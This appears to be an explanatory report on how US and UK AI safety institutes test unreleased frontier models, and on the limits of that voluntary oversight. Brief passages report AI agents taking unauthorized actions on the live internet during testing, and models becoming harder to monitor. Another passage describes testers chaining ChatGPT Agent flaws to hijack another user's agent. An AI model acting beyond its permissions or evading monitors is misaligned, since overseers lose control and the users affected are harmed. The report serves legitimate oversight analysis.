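# Government testing of unreleased AI models as an early form of cleared oversight

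## What are AI safety institutes, unreleased models and cleared oversight?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia followed. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of these companies let the American and British institutes test models before release. Some of this testing is done in classified settings. A few officials can therefore examine, in confidence, a powerful technology that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. Legislatures made roughly the same arrangement decades ago for overseeing their intelligence agencies. How similar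 the two are depends on what the testers see, when they see it, and what one thinks oversight of secret work requires.

### The US center and the UK institute

The US center is a small office in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since October 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, as ABC News explained in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also put the center's budget at $10 million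 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. None of the listed duties gives the center the power to license a model, fine a company or stop a release, and companies first worked with it voluntarily.

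The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had funded with an initial £100 million in April 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle said its work would not change, but the announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and tied the institute more closely to defence and national security bodies. In July 2026 Prime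 Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department that had housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute has more than 100 technical staff.

### From training to public release

A developer trains a model by running a very large neural network over text, code and other data for weeks or months. This produces the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that determines how it responds. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers save intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, along the way. They often keep a "helpful-only" version too, which complies with any request, because researchers get more out of a model without restrictions, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal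 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Government testers can similarly use a reduced-safeguard version, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters, to measure what the model can do without refusals limiting the results.

The next stage is internal use, which often starts while training is still going on. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. The system may have far wider permissions than any customer will get. An internal research system might read the private codebase, write experimental code and launch training runs, whereas a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90 percent of the company's internal code. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal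 Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that its staff "widely used" its Mythos model in the later stages of the model's own development, and that they reported an average fourfold productivity gain from a preview version. In late November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development. Burnham read the passage aloud to a group of MPs, and one of them, Liam Byrne, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

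After that, a developer may open the model to a few outside partners, such as large customers or security companies, under contract and on terms the developer can change. The last stage is public release, when anyone can use the model through an app or a paid connection, or download it and run it on their own machines if the developer publishes the weights. A developer may instead judge its strongest system too risky or too valuable to sell and keep it as an internal-only model, which it uses only in its own work. "Unreleased model" is the broader term for any model that outside customers cannot yet get, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Partner access blurs that line somewhat, since a few outsiders have the model while ordinary customers do not.

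Writers disagree about what counts as internal use. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" in the usual definition. They count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. They argue that the narrower definition leaves out many models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also on sale. That seems right about risk, because permissions and safeguards can differ so much between the two settings that a finding about the product may not apply to the internal copy. But "internal-only" is still worth keeping as a separate category, because a model that never goes on sale never reaches the point at which outsiders expect to test it.

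A government can test a model at any of these stages, whether it is late in training, has been used by employees for months, is being tried by partners, or has been on the market for some time. The US center's agreements provide for evaluation both before and after a model's public release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

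The early kind is usually called pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model's capabilities or safeguards before its release outside the company. "Deployment" here refers to that release, but a company can deploy a model to its own staff long before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. A test can therefore be pre-deployment in the ordinary sense and still take place after the company has used the model for months to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

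### Classification, clearance and cleared oversight

Governments classify information when its disclosure would damage national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rise with the harm officials expect from a leak. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is a formal decision, made after background checks, that a person may handle material up to a given level. Even within that level, holders may see only the information they need for their work.

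An unreleased model is usually a commercial secret rather than classified information, so the company that owns it can show it to whomever it likes. Much of the classified material in a national security test comes from the government. A tester may need state secrets to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct and how much it would help an attacker. The UK government gave this as a reason for having a public institute, arguing that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. A security clearance covers only the government's secrets, so the company's must be protected by a contract such as a non-disclosure agreement.

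Cleared oversight is scrutiny of an organization's secret work by outsiders who have security clearances and report to someone able to act. Congressional and parliamentary intelligence committees are familiar examples. An agency's own security staff don't meet this definition because they are not outsiders, and neither does an outside expert who sees everything but can't report it to anyone with authority.

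Most safety oversight is more public than this. American officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set standards for manufacturers, and anyone who doubts a result can look it up. The argument for doing some AI oversight in private is that the details can be dangerous or commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues point out that a full public account of how a company uses and guards its internal models could reveal its methods to competitors, and could help adversaries, or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend), get around the safeguards. They propose giving the public high-level summaries, and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail through secure channels. Intelligence oversight is arranged in much the same way. In both cases the public cannot check the evidence and has to rely on the people who can, so it is important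 to know how good the closed arrangement is.

### Six tests

Six questions help to settle that. They are easier to keep apart with an invented example, in which a company called Merrow has trained a powerful model named Heron but has not released it.

To pass the test of access, the overseer must see the secret thing itself. If Merrow sends a table of Heron's scores but gives the overseer no way to run Heron, the overseer has only read about the model. Access comes in degrees, and with AI they differ widely. A tester might get a chat window with every safeguard switched on, a version with reduced safeguards, the weights, or a view of Heron working inside Merrow with all the permissions it has there.

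A developer may voluntarily give an overseer access for years, and the lack of a duty to disclose becomes apparent only when disclosure is inconvenient. Merrow could invite the overseer in every spring, then stop after one embarrassing finding. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight of internal systems requires information that only oversight could compel.

Coverage is about whether the overseer sees everything relevant. Merrow might give the overseer excellent access to Heron and never mention a stronger model that its researchers use every day. An overseer would have trouble noticing this gap from outside, because a model used only inside a company doesn't draw the user complaints, academic testing and press coverage that a public product does. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them.

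Even an overseer who knows about every model may see each one only once. The fourth test, continuity, is whether the overseer keeps seeing a model as it changes. Suppose the overseer examines Heron for two weeks in March, and Merrow retrains it in April and connects it to the company's servers in May. The March report then describes a system that no longer exists. Kwon and Casper think internal systems are especially prone to this, because no customer is asking for a stable version and engineers can keep adjusting a model and connecting it to other tools with no release date to mark the change. They draw a comparison with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data.

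Whether an overseer is independent depends on its ties to those who use or promote a model, as well as those who build it. People tend to think of the builder first, as the UK government did when it wrote of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". But a state has its own interests in a powerful model. Merrow's overseer might take no money from Merrow and still answer to a minister who wants Heron for the army and Merrow's next data center for the region. That overseer would be independent of the company but would still have reasons to go easy on it.

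The last element is consequence, or whether the findings can lead to action. It is missing if, for example, the overseer discovers that Heron can break into the control systems of a power grid, but Merrow releases it on the planned date because nobody who read the report had the authority to delay it. A veto is the strongest form, but weaker forms also have some value. A developer may fix a flaw after a private warning, a minister may telephone the chief executive, or a legislature may hear enough to change the law. These weaker forms depend on somebody's willingness to act, often the company's own, so a record of voluntary fixes is evidence of cooperation but does not show what would happen if the developer refused.

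## What do the US testing agreements give the government?

The US center can examine unreleased models because companies have agreed to let it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. None of the five agreements appears to have been published. Outsiders know the terms from two short NIST announcements, a Microsoft blog post and a few remarks from officials, so their understanding depends heavily on the exact wording of press releases.

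### From two memoranda to five agreements

On August 29, 2024, the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced a memorandum of understanding with each of its first two partners. A memorandum of understanding states in writing what two parties intend to do together, and is usually not an enforceable contract. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to them.

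Sixteen companies had already accepted voluntary safety commitments from the Biden White House. FedScoop noted at the time that the memoranda went further because they let officials review the models themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement and said it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported.

NIST had presented the testing as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, but the memoranda stayed in place and testing continued. That September, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of the center's work. The center and the two companies renegotiated the terms at some point before May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a Commerce Department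 spokesperson describing the partnerships as "ongoing" and based on "updated MOUs". The stated purpose of the changes was to fit the agreements to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and to the AI Action Plan, the policy paper that the Trump administration issued in July 2025. Nobody has said publicly which clauses changed, so the 2024 announcement is only a rough guide to what OpenAI and Anthropic now promise.

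NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, while officials were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model. The deals fulfilled a July 2025 pledge to vet models with their developers, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

The Commerce Department removed its announcement from its website within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link first led to an error message and later to the center's site. The department gave no immediate explanation. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the center's site had general information about its program but no specifics of the testing arrangement. NIST's website carries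 the announcement, so the deletion hid little, but that page holds most of what the public knows about the 2026 terms.

### The terms that are public

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as "other research". Testing before release is more valuable because the developer can still fix or delay the model. After release, anyone can buy access, so the agreement is useful mainly for what customers can't get, such as a version of the model with its safeguards off or a conversation with the engineers. In 2024, NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access, and in 2026 that the agreements "enable" evaluation. Neither phrase commits a company to submitting every model, or any particular one.

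NIST says developers "frequently provide" versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This is a substantial concession, since refusals would otherwise hide much of what a model can do. However, "frequently" implies exceptions. If a company provides only the guarded version of a model, the center might still find ways past the refusals, but its results would depend partly on its testers' skill at finding them.

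The 2026 announcement contains two provisions that the 2024 one did not mention. First, the agreements support testing in classified environments, which are facilities and computer systems approved for state secrets. This lets officials ask a model questions that they could not type into a company's ordinary website. Second, the agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that the center convenes. A company that signs with the center, a small office in the Commerce Department, is therefore also opening its model to other parts of the government. The public terms do not specify what those agencies may do with what they learn, such as whether an agency may use a model's newly discovered skill at finding software flaws for its own operations.

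The effort "hinges on information sharing" between the center and the developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A tester who has only the model has to guess what data went into it, which tools it can use, and what the company's own tests found. NIST said the sharing is meant to improve products and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". So part of the center's job is to tell officials how American companies are doing against foreign rivals, which is separate from checking whether a model is safe. NIST has not said what information a company must share for either purpose.

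"Voluntary product improvements" means that the testers report a weakness and the developer decides what to do about it. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 are the main public example. They are good evidence that private warnings can work, but they concerned security flaws, which a company wants to fix anyway because attackers can use them to hurt its customers. The case would be harder if testers found that a model was too capable at something dangerous, because the remedy might be to delay the product or not release it.

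Only Microsoft has described its agreement at any length. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company says that it and NIST will improve methods for adversarial assessment, which means deliberately probing a system for unexpected behavior, misuse and failure, much as carmakers stress-test airbags and brakes. The two sides will build shared frameworks, datasets and workflows. Microsoft says it needs the government for this because institutions like the center have national security expertise that companies lack. The post reads more like a description of a research partnership than of an inspection. A partnership is useful because the people who built a system know where it tends to break. But letting a company help design the tests for its own models is also risky, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the risk is without knowing whether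 the center keeps some tests to itself.

### The count of 40 evaluations

The center's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 comes to about two a month if it started counting with the 2024 memoranda, which is a respectable pace for an office of its size. The total may combine testing before release, assessment after release and other research, because NIST mentioned all three in the sentence directly before it wrote of 40 "such evaluations". It is also a total of evaluations rather than models, and testers who examined one model for cyber skills, then for biological knowledge, then again after an update might count that as one evaluation or three.

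NIST also wrote that some of the tested models "remain unreleased", which could mean that the center has looked at models used only inside companies. The phrase would fit equally well if, on May 5, 2026, a model was two weeks from launch, was an intermediate version that the developer later replaced, or was a finished model that the developer had shelved or was offering only to selected partners. Insurance Journal described the models as "not yet available to the public", which implies a coming release that NIST had not mentioned.

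NIST could clear this up by saying how many of the models it tested had no planned release date, without naming a company or a model. Outsiders still couldn't tell what share of the companies' internal models the center had seen, because they don't know how many there are.

### The terms that are not public

The public terms of the agreements set no minimum for how long before launch testers must get a model, which is probably the most important gap. Testers who get a model two months before launch can design new experiments and check whether the developer's fixes work, while testers who get it three days before can only run the tests they already have.

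They also do not define what a company must submit. The 2024 phrase was "major new models", and a developer could reasonably describe a retrained version of an old model, or a system that combines an old model with powerful new tools, as an update. The company therefore decides for itself whether a model qualifies, and the center may never learn that it made that decision.

The agreements presumably specify who may publish the test findings, since both sides would want to know before starting, but neither has disclosed the terms. If the center needs a company's consent to publish, the published findings will tend to be ones the company finds acceptable, whereas companies have a reason to show the center less if it can publish freely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements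 with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The White House has since planned to show its own framework for reviewing advanced models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

It is also not known how a company can leave an agreement. A clause requiring, say, 90 days' notice would at least warn officials that they were about to lose access to a developer's models. NIST says that the 2026 agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to keep up with AI. Such flexibility lets the center ask for something new without renegotiating, but it may also let a company do less without formally withdrawing.

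### When a company declines

Suppose that Merrow, the invented company from the previous section, signs a memorandum and then refuses to let the center test its Heron model. The center can ask for reasons, remind Merrow of its promise and report the refusal to the commerce secretary. Based on public information, it can do nothing more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements", so the center could not ask a court to enforce them. The center also has no regulatory powers. Parts of the newer agreements may be binding, plausibly including a promise to protect the company's trade secrets. But such a promise would limit what officials may do with a model once they have it, and would not require the company to hand it over.

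As of May 2026, the center also lacked permanent legal standing, and lawmakers had not passed draft legislation to provide it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A commerce secretary who lost interest in testing could legally let the agreements lapse.

Meta released a frontier model called Muse Spark in April 2026 without a testing agreement. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, which was true only if Meta was not counted as one. In June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review, and the administration was pressing it by email, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The headline of Hale (2026) quotes Meta's reply, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Neither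 the company nor the center appears to have announced a signature since then.

The White House invited Meta and other companies to an August briefing on the review framework set up by Trump's June executive order, Semafor reported. In September, Meta signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which covers internal controls and independent audits. Duball described the pact as continuing self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor hired by Meta works for Meta, not the government, and the pact does not by itself let the center run any of Meta's models.

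A company that refuses may still face consequences, because the federal government is also a large customer and has other ways to make life difficult. In March 2026, in a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Anthropic kept its testing agreement with the center throughout. This could mean that technical cooperation survives political fights, or that a company in trouble with one department can't risk offending another. Either way, the pressure comes from outside the agreement and depends on what the administration in office wants.

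### Are voluntary terms good enough?

The best argument for the agreements is that they are already in place. The center signed its first two within a year of its founding, while bills that would require testing before release were still only proposals when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in July 2026. Officials could also rewrite the terms after a change of president without a new law, and testing continued.

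Another argument for voluntary agreements is that they encourage candor. A law that forces a company to hand over a model can't easily make an engineer mention that the model behaves oddly when it has access to a particular tool. People volunteer that sort of information to colleagues they trust, but tend to keep it from inspectors who might use it against the company. For example, developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards, though no law requires it. If a law did, they might send exactly what it specified and route every question through their lawyers.

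But this works best with companies that want to know how their models will perform. A developer that is behind schedule, or that suspects its model will do badly, has the most to gain from skipping a test, and the agreements don't let the center require one. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that the review process in the June executive order is voluntary and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The release of Muse Spark suggests that such gaps already exist. The frontier model went on the market without a testing agreement, and two months later the government was still responding by sending emails.

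Encouraging candor is a good reason to keep the joint research voluntary, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide whether to disclose that a model exists. Congress could require developers to notify the center of each new frontier model, including models they keep for internal use, and keep the deeper cooperation voluntary. But companies would then start arguing over what counts as a new model, which they have little reason to do while no requirement depends on the answer.

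## What access does the UK institute get?

The UK institute wants to test much the same models as the US center, but nearly all the leading developers are American. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is owned by a Californian company. No British law obliges any of these companies to cooperate. The institute has still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, often with safeguards switched off. It lost part of that access in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test their models first, and had regained at least some of it by November.

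### How the institute got its access

In June 2023, five months before the institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That wording allowed for access only after release. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The summit's chair set out their agreement in a statement, not a contract, and it did not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

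Access came slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had yet to let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so that June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes were testing new Anthropic and OpenAI models together. The British government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. These mainly concerned using AI in public services and the wider economy, so testing became one part of a larger relationship in which the companies also wanted things from Britain.

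The institute has never had the legal power to make companies share models. It relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also think the institute has been highly effective under this arrangement, and credit its tests of unreleased models with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. On its website, the institute still promises recruits "priority access to top models", close to what Sunak announced in 2023.

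AISI gets deeper access than customers do. It deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after some of the agents it was testing took unauthorized actions on the live internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in those tests. These classifiers are separate programs that watch a model's traffic and block requests that look like hacking. Ordinary customers can't turn them off, so this kind of test needs the developer's help.

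### Testing access and research partnerships

Companies also share models with the institute for joint research, which is distinct from testing. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind says that it has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. A December 2025 memorandum of understanding broadens the relationship "from testing to include wider, more foundational, research". It provides for shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, along with joint publications and technical discussions.

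The memorandum covers three research topics. The first is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The second is whether a model can follow instructions correctly and still harm the user's emotional wellbeing. The third is AI's effect on jobs, which the two sides will help predict by simulating real-world tasks. These questions are useful, but none requires a model about to be released, and researchers could do much of the work on last year's version.

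Testers examine an unreleased model to learn what it can do while there is still time to act. They have to work to the launch date, and their findings may be unwelcome. A research partnership, by contrast, covers topics that interest both sides, and a three-month delay does little harm. A company can therefore be a generous research partner while keeping its newest model to itself. Microsoft reached its own agreement with the institute in May 2026, the month it signed with the US center, and that deal raises the same question of whether it promises early access to new models or joint work on how to evaluate them.

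Official statements can blur the distinction between working with a company and getting access to a particular model. When reporters asked in September 2026 why the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model, the Cabinet Office replied that it "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That may well have been true, but it did not explain why the institute lacked the model.

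### What ministers have told Parliament

Parliament has also had trouble getting a direct answer. In a written question on January 2, 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute access to Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered on January 14 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

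The question was about models already on the market, so one good reason for secrecy didn't apply: news that the government is testing an unannounced model would tell competitors that a launch was near. The identity of any company that had refused may still have been sensitive. Naming one would have embarrassed it, and an institute that depends on goodwill has good reason to avoid that. But without names, Parliament can't tell which companies cooperate.

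Narayan gave a fuller answer six months later, on July 8, when he told Parliament that the institute already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek. He was defending the voluntary system, though he did not rule out legislation. His evidence is the clearest official account of the institute's coverage. He did not name xAI or Meta, which the January question also covered.

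The word "core" is also vague. It plausibly means each company's main new model and excludes minor updates, specialized versions and systems used only internally. MPs could learn nothing about those from the statement, even if it was accurate. The statement also described the position on one day in July, and within two months it was no longer true for Anthropic.

### The US-first request of September 2026

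At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to vetted American organizations but not to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before releasing a model, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week, so British access had not stopped altogether.

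Early coverage treated the omission as Anthropic's own choice. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined to submit" the model, and described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. However, Anthropic had said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, which suggests that it did not consider itself free to decide alone.

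Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither developer would comment, and the White House did not answer either outlet's questions. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

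Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is firmly known to have missed. On September 22, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second failure in a month to submit a model, but neither company had answered Kelly's questions by the time he published. If the institute did miss these models, it lost less than it did with Mythos 5.1, because it can still use a model on general sale as a customer, with the safeguards on. It could not do so with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations.

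A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. One was that the developers are "American companies", which explains why Washington is able to make the request but doesn't justify it. The other was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a better argument, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks too, and officials may reasonably want to fix the worst ones before anyone else has the model. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, but spies might still steal a model from any additional place that holds it or can reach it.

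Even so, the argument supports only a short head start for American testers. If they go first and the launch date is fixed, British testers may not have enough time left for anything beyond their standard tests. A policy of US review first could therefore weaken the British tests without formally denying anyone access.

The official also told Politico that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with the institute's test of OpenAI's Astra earlier in the month. American agencies may have already finished reviewing Astra by then, or officials may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

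It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. Stan wrote that the White House "asked" them to stop sharing, whereas Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them to. The difference may have meant little in practice. Over the summer the administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos, and later lifted the ban. It had also begun to decide which organizations could join the companies' early-access programs, according to CNBC reporting summarized in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. After that, a company would probably not treat a request from the administration as optional.

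### Did access resume?

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher, also summarizing the Telegraph, attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan and says it restored access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is uncertain whether Google DeepMind ever withheld anything.

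The institute's later publications confirm that it regained access to Anthropic's models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), dated December 2, attributes its findings to "our pre-deployment testing". The models it covers include a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, as the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 explained in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so within about a month of the reported reversal the institute had received the successor to the model it missed.

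The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, the institute reports results for OpenAI's newest model with its cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI must have cooperated, but it could have done so after the model's release in November, and the abstract gives no date for the tests.

The December 2 results also include a model that the institute calls only DERWENT. According to 凤凰网科技, it was the newest model tested, and the institute did not disclose who made it. It could be an unreleased model whose developer wanted to stay anonymous. If so, the institute's access extends beyond public products, and code names are a sensible way to publish findings without revealing a company's plans. But outsiders can't easily use an anonymous result, because they can't tell whether the model was ever released or whether its developer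 fixed the problems.

None of this shows whether American testers still go first. The administration may have dropped the rule, or it may be finishing its own reviews sooner.

### Permission from a company and its government

The September 2026 episode showed that the institute needs the developer's government to consent, or at least not to object, as well as the developer itself. Until then, the obvious weakness of the British arrangement was that a company might lose interest, but Anthropic had worked with the institute for more than two years and may have been willing to continue. British officials can win a developer's consent by being useful. They have less influence over its government, whose position can depend on trade, defence or politics in Washington.

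One could read the outcome more favorably. A minister complained in private, the administration changed its mind within weeks, and the institute got the next Mythos model. Informal arrangements between allies often work like this, and a lawsuit would have taken much longer. Restoring access also didn't appear to keep Britain quiet. Narayan was due to give a speech on October 12, the day after the Telegraph's report, warning that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

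But the interruption affected Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most powerful model, which specialized in cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields in which governments most fear misuse. If access tends to fail for the models that Washington considers most sensitive, a count of all the models tested will overstate British coverage. One episode isn't enough to establish such a pattern. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November after the reversal, described the institute's way of working as having been "under threat".

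A British law would solve only part of this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate over ordinary products. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so that condition would not have applied to it. Britain could not force an American company to export a model that the American government wanted to keep in the United States.

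The US center could share its findings, but British officials would be unable to check them by running the model themselves. The institute can also test open-weight models, which anyone may download, without permission from a company or a foreign government. It has found that recent open-weight models match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute lost all early access, testing open-weight models would still give it a rough idea of what the most restricted American systems could do, but several months late.

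## What have government testers found in unreleased models?

The American and British institutes published their first joint results in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. They compared each with earlier models on biology, hacking and software tasks. Both models are now far behind the best current ones, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The most detailed findings since then have come from Britain, partly because the US center has stopped publishing its own.

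The published cases cover only a small part of the testing. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years, in addition to the 40-odd evaluations that NIST counted. The published cases may also make the companies look better than a full record would, because companies have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed than one they left unfixed.

### Levels of access

A tester with an ordinary customer account can find out whether someone can beat a model's safeguards, but can't see everything the model can do because it refuses some requests. Testing the same safeguarded product a few weeks before release gives the developer time to fix problems, but the model still refuses those requests.

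The UK institute's hacking results from December 2026 come from models with reduced safeguards. They show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past every filter, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do.

Developers have sometimes let testers examine the safeguards too. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses to monitor for misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Testers who can see the monitoring models' output can learn how close a failed attack came to working and whether a successful one was flagged, while an outside attacker usually learns only whether the attack worked.

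The UK institute has also used models' written reasoning, mainly to study whether a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. No published government finding comes from observing a model while its developer uses it internally, with all the permissions it has there.

### Flaws in the 2025 safeguards

In 2025 the US center found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other defenses. But the testers combined them with a known type of attack and took over another user's agent about half the time, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI has said it fixed the problem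 within one business day.

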